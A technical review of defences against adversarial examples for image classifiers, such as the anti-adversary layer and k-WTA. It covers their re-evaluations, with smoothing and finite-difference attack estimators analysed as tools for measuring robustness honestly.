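| MART | 56.8% → 80.5% | 64.9% → 78.0% | 56.8% → 76.8% |
| HYDRA | 57.7% → 80.4% | 65.0% → 78.8% | 57.6% → 76.4% |
| AWP | 60.5% → 80.7% | 66.2% → 80.7% | 60.5% → 79.2% |

The gain under AutoAttack averages about 19 points. On CIFAR-100, the layer raised one network's accuracy from 29.0% to 40.7% and another's from 29.2% to 39.6%.

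These gains would be remarkable for a component that needs no training, but the same table shows a sign of gradient obfuscation. Square has less information than the gradient attacks, and without the layer it was 6 to 8 points weaker than the best of them on every base model except TRADES. With the layer, it equalled or beat them on all five models. Xiao and colleagues had looked for this sign in k-WTA and not found it. The layer also made FAB almost ineffective. On the HYDRA network, FAB reduced accuracy to 58.4% without the layer but only to 87.9% with it, about one point below accuracy on clean images.

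### The theoretical case for the layer

Alfarra and colleagues support the layer with a theorem about SimBA, a black-box attack that picks a direction q, tries both x + εq and x − εq, and keeps whichever has the higher loss. The theorem supposes that the layer takes one step along the same q, towards lower loss, of size (1 − c)ε. The two steps partly cancel, which leaves the attacker with an effective step of cε. For c between 0 and 1, the number of queries that guarantees a given level of progress then grows by the factor

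G(c) = (ρ/n − Mε/2) / [c · (ρ/n − cMε/2)]

where n is the number of input values, M limits how fast the loss gradient can change, and ρ is the size to which the attacker wants to bring the gradient. For small ε, this is roughly 1/c, so a layer step 90% as long as the attacker's makes the attack about ten times as expensive. If the layer's step is at least as long as the attacker's, the theorem has SimBA failing however many queries it makes. The paper's appendix proves a similar result for white-box gradient ascent.

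The proof adds the layer's shift to the attacker's running image, as if the layer undid part of the attacker's work at every step. In the actual defence, the shift is temporary, so the attacker's image keeps the whole of each step, and the layer computes a new shift the next time it receives the image. The proof also assumes that the base model still predicts the right label. Once the attacker's steps have together changed the prediction to a wrong label, the layer raises confidence in that label.

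### Why adversarial examples should carry over

The designers described this problem in their worst-case analysis. An attacker who knows about the layer can ignore it and look for a perturbation δ that makes the base model f mislabel x + δ. The layer then takes the wrong label as its ŷ and increases f's confidence in it, so g also mislabels x + δ.

Alfarra and colleagues conclude that the robust accuracy of the base model f is a lower bound on that of the defended model g. Their argument actually gives an upper bound, because if every perturbation that fools f also fools g, g cannot be more robust than f under the worst perturbation. A lower bound requires the converse, that the layer never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the layer always preserves the base model's label, both bounds hold, so the two robust accuracies are equal and the true gain is zero.

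They regard an attacker with full knowledge of the defence as the least realistic case, and they argue that black-box robustness is a reasonable way to choose between two models that tie in the worst case. That argument is fair for a deployed system whose model is secret, but it does not justify treating the white-box figures as measures of robustness.

The argument for exact carry-over relies on the layer preserving labels, which the update doesn't guarantee. Lowering the loss for ŷ raises its probability. If that probability was already at least one half, ŷ remains the prediction, because no other class can reach one half. If it was lower, another class may gain more and overtake ŷ. For example, probabilities of 0.40 for ŷ and 0.35 and 0.25 for two other classes could become 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, which lowers the loss for ŷ but changes the prediction to the second class. A step of 0.15 per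 pixel value is also large enough to overshoot, which may raise the loss for ŷ.

The clean accuracies show that labels sometimes change. On CIFAR-10 at the usual setting, the layer lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.04 points. On CIFAR-100, one network fell from 59.37% to 58.42%, a net loss of 95 correct predictions on the 10,000 test images. Top probabilities below one half are presumably more common with 100 classes. Croce and colleagues also saw occasional label changes, which they attributed to numerical inaccuracy and which disappeared with a smaller step.

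A label change could correct the prediction on an adversarial example as well as make the prediction on a clean image wrong. An attacker can guard against the correction by continuing to perturb the image after the base model's label has changed, until the model assigns high confidence to the wrong label. The attacker can also test each candidate on the defended model and keep only those that work.

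### The 2022 re-evaluation

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation at prediction time, including the anti-adversary layer. They chose the layer's strongest reported result, 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the AWP network, and used the designers' code with K = 2 and α = 0.15.

They first made adversarial examples on the base model alone, using an improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and then tested them on the defended model. Both models had a robust accuracy of 63.7%, which is 15.5 points below the claimed figure, even though the attack did not try to find a gradient through the layer. Even 63.7% is probably too high, since the full AutoAttack had already reduced the base model to 60.5% in the designers' own tests.

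They also ran RayS, a black-box attack that reads only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries, it left both the defended model and the base model with 66.6% accuracy. The designers had also tried label-only attacks, on 100 images. One of these left accuracy at 86.0% both with and without the layer, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. Croce and colleagues suspect that this attack was misused or had too few iterations. Even so, the matching 86.0% figures were a clue, because the layer made no difference to an attack that ignored the scores.

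This result changes the interpretation of the ablation in the original paper. With a single step of size 0.15, the AWP network had 74.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two steps gave 79.2%, and accuracy kept rising up to five steps. Alfarra and colleagues took the trend as confirmation that solving the minimisation better makes the classifier more robust. But if the label stays the same, the same perturbations succeed for any number of steps, and the extra steps only made them harder to find with AutoAttack.

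Five of the nine defences used a base model that was already robust, and none of the five improved on it. The anti-adversary layer did not reduce robustness. Hedge Defense, a related method that raises the loss summed over all classes before classifying, had a reported robust accuracy of 65.7%, but the re-evaluation measured 61.0%, two percentage points below its base model alone.

### What an attacker who sees only scores loses

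The layer does make scores less useful to an attacker who relies on them. Against an undefended network, the attacker can use small changes in the score to judge whether the image is getting closer to the decision boundary. The defended model returns the score of an image that the layer has already moved away from the boundary. In the one-dimensional example, the base model's probability for class A falls from 88% to 50% as x goes from 0.1 to 0, while the defended model's stays above 99.7% until the label flips. Croce and colleagues describe this as a flattening of the loss surface that causes numerical problems for PGD and for score-based attacks such as Square. This is compatible with the jumps that Eustratiadis and colleagues emphasise, because a surface can be flat in most places and change abruptly in others.

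This explains the large gains against NES and Bandits, which need informative scores. Those gains may have some practical value if attackers are committed to such a method and have few queries. But anyone who receives scores also receives the predicted label, and can switch to a label-only attack. Under Square, accuracy was 66.2% for the AWP base model and 80.7% for the defended one. RayS, which uses only labels, reduced the defended model's accuracy to 66.6%, removing almost all of the apparent gain.

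### Test-time counterattacks for CLIP

Later work has applied the idea to larger models. CLIP represents images and captions as embeddings (lists of numbers that encode their content) in a shared space, and classifies an image by finding the caption with the most similar embedding. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) propose a defence that perturbs each suspicious image before CLIP classifies it. For comparison, they also adapt the anti-adversary layer to CLIP by having it increase the image's similarity to the best-matching caption.

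The attacker has CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know about the defence, so every adversarial example is made using the undefended model. The experiment therefore directly tests whether those examples also fool the defended model. The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets under ten steps of PGD.

| Defence | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Adapted anti-adversary layer | 12.0% | 0.5% |
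| Test-time counterattack | 39.2% | 20.6% |

The adapted layer did not preserve every label, or its row would match the first one. At the smaller ε, it restored the correct label for about nine attacked images in a hundred. It also changed labels on ordinary images, lowering clean accuracy from 61.5% to 57.4%. The adapted objective makes such changes easier because it raises the similarity to one caption without regard to the others, and another caption's similarity may rise more. At ε = 4/255, the layer restored almost no correct labels, probably because PGD had room to push the images further into the wrong class, where a small shift no longer brings them back.

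The counterattack instead relies on an observation by Xing and colleagues that slight random noise moves an adversarial image's embedding unusually little. The defence adds such noise and measures the movement relative to the size of the embedding. If the result is 0.2 or more, the defence keeps the noise and stops. Otherwise, it takes a few gradient steps to move the embedding as far as possible from where it started, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255, and combines the results in a weighted sum. The random noise makes the method non-deterministic.

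The counterattack pushes an image away from its current embedding instead of deeper into its current class, so it can replace a wrong label with the right one, and the carry-over argument doesn't apply to it. However, its 39.2% accuracy was measured against an attacker who doesn't account for the counterattack. Under the same attack, combining CLIP's predictions on nine flipped and cropped versions of each image reached 33.3%, which suggests that many of these adversarial examples were fragile. The counterattack added much less accuracy when CLIP had already undergone adversarial training. It added 2.5 points for one such model and 2.1 for another, although it added 13.9 for a third, which was trained without labels.

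Xing and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks can circumvent defences of this type, and their appendix discusses attackers who know about the counterattack. Such an attacker could plausibly search for adversarial images whose embeddings move by a normal amount under noise, so that the defence does not act on them. Until a strong attack of this kind has failed, the figures measure resistance only to attackers who do not know about the counterattack.

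### Training with anti-adversaries

Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023) do train on anti-adversaries, in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*. They define an anti-adversary as the version of a training image, within ε of the original, that has the lowest loss for the label in the dataset:

x_anti = x + argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

Training with anti-adversaries uses the label y from the dataset, whereas the anti-adversary layer uses the model's own prediction. After training, the network classifies the unperturbed image in one forward pass, so it has none of the jumps that the layer creates.

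The aim is to decide which training images to perturb adversarially. If an image has the wrong label, an adversarial perturbation raises its loss and gives the mistake more influence on the weights. An anti-adversarial perturbation lowers the loss and reduces that influence. Zhou and colleagues also want to even out accuracy between classes, because ordinary adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on the harder ones. They analyse a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes. In this case, perturbing the harder class adversarially and the easier one anti-adversarially moves the decision boundary towards the easier class, which reduces errors on the harder one. It also allows a wider range of boundary positions than adversarial perturbations alone.

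For real networks, they minimise the average over training images of

a · [L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x), f(x_adv))] + b · L(f(x_anti), y)

where x_adv is the adversarial version of the image. The first bracket is the TRADES loss. A small second network chooses the weights a and b, which sum to 1, from six features of each image, such as its current loss and the size of its class. The researchers tune this second network on 300 correctly labelled images per class. The size of the perturbation also varies by image or by class, and additional constraints limit the differences in error between classes.

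The two versions of the method had robust accuracies of 71.4% and 70.7% on CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network, an ε of 8/255 in training and ten attack iterations. The paper gives 43.6% for standard adversarial training and 50.7% for the better of two TRADES settings. Clean accuracy was 85.4% and 86.1%, slightly above most of the alternatives. Nearly all of the gain in robust accuracy came from the anti-adversaries. Varying only the size of the perturbations brought robust accuracy to 48.1%, while adding anti-adversaries with a fixed size brought it to 71.3%.

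A gain of more than 20 points should be tested with a stronger attack than this one. The much larger AWP network had 60.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the paper's main text gives no AutoAttack result for the new method. There is also doubt about the baselines. Zhou and colleagues took the baseline figures for the standard dataset from an earlier paper. In their own experiment with 20% wrong labels, the better TRADES setting had 62.6% robust accuracy, 12 points more than with correct labels, and every other baseline in both comparisons improved too. Wrong labels are unlikely to help so consistently, so the two sets of tests may have differed in some other way. The new method still led in the experiment with wrong labels, but by only about 9 points.

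None of this establishes that training with anti-adversaries makes the loss surface rugged. The main text neither plots the surface nor measures how far the loss departs from its first-order prediction, and the theory concerns linear classifiers, whose loss is smooth. Qin and colleagues found that training against a very weak attack can accidentally produce a convoluted surface, so a method that exempts some images from adversarial perturbation might do the same. Applying their measure of local linearity and a black-box attack to the trained network would test this directly.

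## How to estimate an attack direction by smoothing

To attack a rugged defence, one needs the direction in which the loss rises over distances comparable to ε, rather than the slope at a single point. The gradient of the loss averaged over random noise around the input gives this direction, and attackers can estimate it in two ways. The two estimates agree on a continuous surface but can point in opposite directions on a surface with jumps.

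### The smoothed loss

Write L(x) for the loss of a fixed network at input x, leaving out the true label. The smoothed loss is

L_σ(x) = E[L(x + η)], with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Each of the d input values receives its own Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of L over this noise is also called the Weierstrass transform of L. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) uses that name for the same operation applied to a classifier's outputs as a defence.

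The smoothed loss has a gradient everywhere, even where L jumps. To see why, write the average as an integral over all points t, where φ_σ is the density of the noise:

L_σ(x) = ∫ L(t) · φ_σ(t − x) dt

Now x appears only inside the Gaussian density, which is perfectly smooth. Differentiating with respect to x therefore never requires a derivative of L:

∇L_σ(x) = (1/σ²) ∫ L(t) · (t − x) · φ_σ(t − x) dt = E[L(x + η) · η] / σ²

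L can have any number of jumps, provided that it doesn't grow too fast far from x. *GREAT Score* (2023) includes a lemma that if a function takes values between 0 and 1, its smoothed version changes by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of Euclidean distance, which is about 25 for σ = 8/255. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) shows that if a loss has size at most M, the gradient of its smoothed version changes by at most 2M/σ² per unit of distance. Neither limit depends on how rugged the original function is.

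### Two estimators

The integral runs over 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image, so attackers have to estimate it from random samples. The finite-difference estimate uses only loss values:

(1/n) · Σ [L(x + ηᵢ) − L(x − ηᵢ)] · ηᵢ / (2σ²)

The estimator is antithetic, meaning it uses each noise vector twice, with opposite signs. The vector ηᵢ gets a positive weight in the estimate if the loss is higher at x + ηᵢ than at x − ηᵢ, and a negative weight if it is lower. This pairing doesn't change the estimate's expected value, because η and −η are equally likely.

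Averaging L(x + η) · η / σ² directly is also correct on average, but much noisier, because a loss of 2 doubles every noise vector even where the surface is flat. Taking differences cancels the constant part of the loss.

Gradient averaging uses the network's own gradients at the noisy copies:

(1/m) · Σ ∇L(x + ηᵢ)

On a smooth surface, estimating the attack direction from gradients takes far less computation than estimating it from loss values to the same precision, because one backward pass returns all d components of a gradient, while a loss value is a single number.

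If L is continuous and consists of smooth pieces, integration by parts shows that both estimators have the gradient of the smoothed loss as their expected value. This holds despite the kinks in a ReLU network. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result for robot control, where the outcome can jump depending on whether one object just touches or just misses another. The paper's estimator based on values remains unbiased when the function jumps, but its proof for averaged gradients rules out jumps by requiring the system to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

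The missing part has an exact form. For a function of one variable with jumps of size J₁, J₂, … at the points t₁, t₂, …,

L_σ′(x) = E[L′(x + η)] + Σ Jₖ · φ_σ(tₖ − x).

Gradient averaging estimates the first term and omits the second, which sums the jumps, each weighted by its size and its closeness to x. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) derives the version for many dimensions, where the jumps lie on surfaces and the sum becomes an integral over them. These surfaces matter even though they have no volume and a random sample almost never lands on one, because moving x shifts the share of the noise that falls on each side of a surface, which changes the average. The paper gives a counterexample to the argument that surfaces without volume can be ignored.

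One proposed correction samples the boundary surfaces directly. It works well for a modest number of flat boundaries with known equations, but it looks impractical for a k-WTA layer with 65,536 values and 6,553 winners, which has about 387 million pairs of a winner and a loser that might swap. The finite-difference estimate includes the jumps without locating them.

### A staircase that misleads averaged gradients

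Consider the function

f(x) = 1.5h⌊x/h⌋ − 0.5x,

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and h is a small step width. Between multiples of h, the function falls with slope −0.5. At each multiple of h, it jumps up by 1.5h. Over one full step it gains 1.5h − 0.5h = h, so the trend is +1.

The gradient of f is −0.5 wherever it exists, so any average of gradients is also −0.5, for any σ and any number of samples. An attacker who averages gradients to try to raise f will move left, which is the wrong direction.

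If h = 0.01, x = 0.005, σ = 0.03 and the noise draw is η = 0.03, then f(0.035) = 0.0275 and f(−0.025) = −0.0325, so the finite-difference estimate is 0.06 · 0.03 / (2 · 0.03²) = 1. Estimates from different draws vary, but they average to the slope of the trend.

The same thing can happen in k-WTA. Take a layer with values (3, 2, 1.99, 0.5), k = 2 and a single output with weights (1, 2, 1, 0), and add noise with σ = 0.1 to the four values. The third value is in the top two in about 47% of draws, and the output's derivative with respect to it is then 1, so gradient averaging gives about +0.47. But it gets there by displacing the second value, which has twice the weight. The output drops by about 2 at the swap, so the true slope of the smoothed output is about −5.1.

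Gradient averaging does better with the weights (1, 1, −2, 0). It gives about −0.94 for the third value, while the true slope is about −18. The estimate's magnitude is nearly 20 times too small, but its sign is right, and PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only signs. We can't tell from theory alone which case is more common in a trained network, so gradient averaging may work against k-WTA in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to.

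The anti-adversary layer is probably the easier target for gradient averaging. In the layer's one-dimensional example, with log-odds of 20x and a shift of 0.3, averaging gradients at x = 0.01 with σ = 0.03 gives a slope of about −7, while the true smoothed slope is about −83. An attacker following either slope would reduce x. The averaged gradients come from the base model, whose adversarial examples usually also fool the defended model.

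Gradient averaging may stop in the wrong place even when it starts in the right direction. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives the example of maximising the average of −0.5θ² plus a step that adds 1 when θ plus a standard Gaussian draw is at least zero. The averaged gradient is −θ, which is zero at θ = 0, but the true gradient there is 0.40 and the maximum is near θ = 0.37.

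### Why the samples give no warning

Sample variance, the usual check on an estimate, doesn't detect the error on the staircase. Every sampled gradient there is −0.5, so the variance is zero even though the estimate is wrong.

Replacing each jump with a very steep ramp makes the function continuous and gradient averaging formally unbiased, but it doesn't help much. Suppose a jump of size 1 becomes a ramp of width 0.0001 centred on x, and σ = 8/255. Each noisy copy has a probability of about 0.0013 of landing on the ramp. With 16 copies, all of them miss it about 98% of the time, and the ramp adds nothing to the attacker's slope estimate. In the other 2% of cases it usually adds 625, while the true contribution is about 12.7. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". In their simulation of a ball-throwing task, gradient averaging stalled in a flat region, while the value-based estimator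 found the minimum.

One estimator takes little compute and the other handles jumps, so it makes sense to combine them. The usual method weights each estimate by the other's variance, but on the staircase this puts all the weight on the averaged gradient, which is wrong there. Suh and colleagues therefore limit the averaged gradient's weight when the two estimates are far apart.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, found that this method needed tuning for each task and many samples. They propose a simpler check, which compares how much the function values vary with how much the gradients vary. Averaged gradients pass if

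Var[∇f] + allowance ≥ 2(1 − c) · Var[f]/σ² − 2‖mean gradient‖²,

where the allowance covers sampling error and c, which they set to 0.3, permits some departure from a quadratic shape. For an exactly quadratic function with c = 0 and no allowance, the two sides are equal. On a fine staircase, the left side is zero and the right side is about 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the check fails, as it should. An attacker could run the same check on noisy copies of an image, since it needs only their losses and gradients.

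Onoda and colleagues also found that the bias hardly mattered on standard robotics tasks, where controlling the variance was enough for strong results. This may not hold for k-WTA, because the jumps in the robotics tasks come from contact between objects and are only occasional.

### How many samples finite differences need

The finite-difference estimate pays for its reliability in samples. The best case is a loss that is linear near x, so that L(x + η) = L(x) + g · η for some gradient g. Scale g to length 1 and write η = σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise. Each pair then contributes (g · z)z, which has two parts:

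- Along g, the average over n pairs has mean 1 and variance 2/n.
- In each of the d − 1 perpendicular directions, it has mean 0 and variance 1/n.

The expected squared length of the estimate is therefore 1 + 2/n + (d − 1)/n = 1 + (d + 1)/n. Since the part along g is about 1, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly

1 / √(1 + (d + 1)/n).

A cosine of 1 means a perfect direction, and 0 means a useless one. The last column below gives the share of components with the correct sign, assuming all components of g are equally large.

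| Pairs n | Cosine at d = 3,072 | Correct signs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 150 | 0.22 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 0.87 | 96% |

Eight pairs still give a better direction than a random guess, which typically has a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Errors from different PGD steps also partly cancel if the trend stays the same. But an attack with eight pairs per step needs a great many steps, and its failure is weak evidence of robustness. Larger images need more pairs. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 10,000 pairs give a cosine of only 0.25, and reaching 0.87 takes about 490,000 pairs.

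Ruggedness adds to the cost. Suppose that the loss is a linear trend plus fluctuations with standard deviation ρ, and that the fluctuations at the two ends of a pair are unrelated. The number of pairs needed for a given cosine then grows by a factor of about

1 + ρ² / (2σ²‖g‖²).

Here σ‖g‖ is the typical change in the trend from one noise vector. If the fluctuations are three times that size, the attacker needs about 5.5 times as many pairs, and 10,000 pairs give a cosine of about 0.61 instead of 0.87. A rugged defence can therefore increase the computation the attack needs without making it impossible.

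To break k-WTA, Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 noisy copies per step with σ = 8/255, in 10,000 opposite pairs, or two million copies per image over 100 steps. Their text proposes estimating the gradient by finite differences, but their printed formula adds up the network's own gradients at x + δ and x − δ. The formula also divides by σ, which makes sense for finite differences but has no purpose when averaging gradients. SecML-Torch describes the attack as a finite-difference method that never computes the network's gradient. This reading seems more likely, and it would also explain why the attack used so many samples.

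### Choosing the noise level

If σ is too small, the noisy copies rarely cross a jump, and smoothing changes little. On the staircase, the exact slope of the smoothed function depends on σ as follows:

| σ | Lowest slope | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|
| h/10 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| h/4 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| h/2 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

At σ = h/10, the slope in the middle of a step is still the misleading −0.5, even with perfect estimation. At h/4 it is positive everywhere, and at h/2 the steps have almost vanished. The noise therefore has to be at least comparable to the distance between jumps. This is easy for k-WTA. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted its output along a random direction, the output stayed roughly constant and then flipped to a new level within a change of 0.1% to the input. A σ of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range, is therefore large enough.

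If σ is too large, the average describes a region that has little to do with the images the attacker may use. In d = 3,072 dimensions, almost all noise vectors have a length close to σ√d. With σ = ε = 8/255 this is about 1.7, the same as the distance from the clean image to a corner of the allowed set. Many noisy copies therefore lie outside the set, which is acceptable because only the final image has to respect the limit. At σ = 0.1 the copies are more than three times as far from the clean image. The naturally trained k-WTA network misclassifies about half of all images with that much noise, so their average loss contains little information about small perturbations.

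A larger σ also makes the trend larger relative to the fluctuations, so the attacker needs fewer samples. The sensible range for σ therefore runs from the spacing of the jumps up to roughly ε, and an attacker should try several values within it.

An image with a high smoothed loss may still fail to fool the real network, because the actual loss at any point is the smoothed loss plus a local fluctuation, which can be negative. The attacker should therefore test the real network at every step and keep any image that fools it, instead of relying on the final image.

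### The WT-PGD algorithm

Eustratiadis and colleagues built gradient averaging into PGD and called the result WT-PGD, after the Weierstrass transform. The attacker chooses the number of steps k, the number of noisy copies m, the step size α, the limit ε and the noise level σ. For a deterministic defence, the algorithm is:

1. Start at x̃ = x + z, where each component of z is uniformly random between −ε and ε.
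2. Draw m noisy copies X̃ᵢ = x̃ + ηᵢ, with ηᵢ from N(0, σ²I).
3. Compute the loss gradient at each copy and average them: ω = (1/m) · Σ ∇L(X̃ᵢ).
4. Move to x̃ + α · sign(ω).
5. Project x̃ back into the allowed set.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until k rounds are complete, then return x̃.

For a randomised defence, step 3 also averages over several runs of the network at each copy, which adds EOT to the smoothing. Everything else is ordinary PGD, so the same replacement works in other gradient-based attacks.

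Their settings were ε = 8/255, α = 0.01, σ = 0.05 and m = 16, with 10 or 100 steps. An attack therefore takes 160 or 1,600 gradients per image, a tiny number compared with two million copies. They chose σ from a sensitivity study in which the attack was strongest at about 0.05. This value applies to "normalized images". If that means pixel values divided by their standard deviation, and not just scaled to between 0 and 1, the noise is smaller than 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale.

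The choice of m = 16 is based on a test with up to 32 copies, in which the attack hardly improved beyond 16. But that test covered randomised defences combined with EOT, so it doesn't establish that 16 copies are enough for k-WTA. Even a plateau on k-WTA would be weak evidence, because gradient averaging on the staircase gives the same wrong answer however many samples it uses.

Eustratiadis and colleagues present ω as the slope of the smoothed surface. For a continuous loss, ω equals that slope on average. For k-WTA and the anti-adversary layer, ω leaves out the jumps in the loss, so WT-PGD's success against both defences must come from the information about the trend that remains in the gradients between the jumps.

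### What the error theorem covers

The paper supports the method with a theorem about the averaged loss L̂(x) = (1/m) · Σ L(x + ηᵢ). Let K be the largest rate at which the loss can change per unit of distance in the input. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|L̂(x) − L_σ(x)| ≤ Kσ · √(4d · ln(1/δ)/m) + 2K · ln(1/δ)/(3m).

The error shrinks as m grows, but the theorem requires a finite K, which a loss with jumps cannot have. The theorem therefore covers neither k-WTA nor the anti-adversary layer, the two deterministic defences in the paper's experiments.

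The proof has a gap even for continuous networks. It assumes that x lies in a ball of radius 1 and that the range of the sampled losses is therefore at most K. But Gaussian noise has no maximum length, and at σ = 0.05 a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has length 2.8. The bound is also very loose. With m = 16 and δ = 0.05, it is about 2.5K, while a single noise vector of typical length can change the loss by at most 2.8K. A standard inequality for Lipschitz functions of Gaussian noise has no factor of d and gives about 0.03K for the same settings.

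A more serious limitation is that the theorem bounds the error in the loss, while the attack uses the gradient. On the staircase, L̂ is an average of m shifted staircases. As m grows, its jumps become smaller and more numerous, and its values approach a line with slope +1. But its gradient between the jumps is −0.5 for every m, so the attack direction is the opposite of the correct one however closely L̂ approximates the loss.

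Assuming a bounded loss instead of a Lipschitz network would remove the first problem. If the loss always lies between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded samples strays from its expected value, gives

|L̂(x) − L_σ(x)| ≤ B · √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any number of jumps and any number of dimensions. At δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.34B for 16 copies and 0.01B for 20,000. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but an attacker can cap it or use the probability of a wrong label, for which B = 1.

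Boundedness also gives a limit on the error in the gradient, provided that the attacker uses finite differences. Half the difference within a pair is at most B/2, so the root-mean-square error of the estimate from n pairs is at most

B√d / (2σ√n).

Suh and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for their value-based estimator, which also doesn't depend on how steep the function is. With B = 1, d = 3,072 and σ = 8/255, the bound is about 9 for 10,000 pairs and about 310 for eight. The smoothed gradient can't be longer than about 25, so the bound is informative only in the first case. The function being bounded gives no comparable guarantee for gradient averaging, because extra copies only bring the estimate closer to a value that omits the jumps.

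## What smoothing attacks found

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-WTA using 20,000 noisy copies of the image per step and reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.16%. In 2022, Eustratiadis and colleagues used 16 copies per step, and their k-WTA network kept 30.7% accuracy. They also tested the anti-adversary layer, which kept 25.9%. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the two k-WTA figures could both be correct even for a single network. But someone who saw only the 2022 figure would think k-WTA was far more robust than someone who had seen the 2020 figure.

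### Gaps in the original evaluation of k-WTA

Tramèr and colleagues first questioned the original evaluation, mainly because Xiao and colleagues had never attacked the network directly through its scores or predicted labels. The only black-box test was a transfer attack from a separately trained network, which Xiao and colleagues considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same architecture but different starting weights can end up with very different internal representations. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below roughly 50%. The claimed robust accuracies for k-WTA on CIFAR-10 were 13.1% with natural training and about 50% with adversarial training, so transfer attacks could hardly have refuted either.

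The original evaluation also relied on the assumption that gradient-based attacks are always stronger than gradient-free ones. Tramèr and colleagues give the counterexample of an undefended network that rounds its final scores to very fine steps. Its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, so PGD fails. The rounding doesn't make the network more robust, and an attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing points far enough apart for their rounded scores to differ.

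They had several smaller objections:

- The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, which may be too few to converge.
- Nobody repeated them from new starting points, although this often lowers accuracy by ten points or more.
- There was no plot of accuracy against perturbation size, which can help to expose gradient masking.
- The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks minimise the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm), while the evaluation limited the change to each pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm).

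Reported accuracy under attacks that optimise the wrong distance was often within a few points of accuracy under PGD, when it should have been much higher. Carlini–Wagner was even the strongest white-box attack against the adversarially trained ReLU network, which suggests that the other attacks weren't at full strength.

### From 400 steps of PGD to a smoothing attack

Tramèr and colleagues tested the designers' released ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, with γ = 0.1 and ε = 8/255. They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss swung up and down throughout, and the attack made no reliable progress on average. It still found adversarial examples, but seemingly by chance. They suspected that the fluctuations might create adversarial examples near inputs that a ReLU network would classify correctly with high confidence.

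They then moved a clean image in a random direction and plotted the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The plot showed the plateaus and sudden flips within a 0.1% change to the input. An attack's full allowance of 8/255 is about 30 times as large as that change.

This explained why the long PGD run failed. Each gradient is valid only on the current plateau, so extra steps only produce more gradients with the same limitation. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expected an attack to work if it queried the network over a wider neighbourhood and estimated the slope from finite differences.

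Their final attack smoothed the loss with σ = 8/255 and ran for 100 steps, a quarter as many as the failed PGD run. Accuracy fell to 0% for the naturally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Almost all of the 50% accuracy claimed for the second network was therefore obscurity in the sense of Uesato and colleagues. An adversarially trained ReLU network keeps more than 40% accuracy under strong attacks, so k-WTA had cancelled nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

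Tramèr and colleagues report only this setting, so their result doesn't show how many copies the attack needs. They may have used far more than necessary.

### Which estimator broke k-WTA

Because the text of the 2020 study proposes finite differences while its formula averages gradients, later researchers have read the attack both ways. *Beware the Black-Box* follows the formula. It describes a special averaging technique for estimating the network's gradient, and it treats querying the network as a hypothesis that Tramèr and colleagues never tested. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, follow the text and attribute the 0.16% result to the score-based attack NES.

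The wording of the original chapter suggests that the successful attack used finite differences. In an exercise at the end, Tramèr and colleagues ask whether a smooth approximation of k-WTA would work "instead of performing a black-box attack". Their first lesson is that score-based or label-based attacks can match or beat gradient attacks when a defence masks gradients. Neither remark makes much sense if the attack averaged gradients.

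If the attack used finite differences, we can't tell from its success whether averaged gradients, which leave out the jumps, are enough to break k-WTA.

### Later tests of the same defence

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues re-tested k-WTA on 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). Their team included Carlini, one of the four researchers behind the 2020 attack, so the two studies are not fully independent. To find out why attacks fail, they tracked several warning signs during each run.

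PGD as originally configured left the network with 67% accuracy. On 23% of the images, it reached an adversarial example but kept going and returned a final image that the network classified correctly. Keeping the adversarial example would have lowered accuracy to 44% without any change to the gradients. Pintor and colleagues found the same mistake in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries.

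Checking only the final image misses especially many adversarial examples on a rugged surface, where each step is partly a random draw. If each of 40 steps had an independent 2% chance of landing on an adversarial example, the final image would fool the network 2% of the time, but at least one of the 40 images would do so about 55% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, but the same mechanism would explain why Tramèr and colleagues saw adversarial examples turn up by chance.

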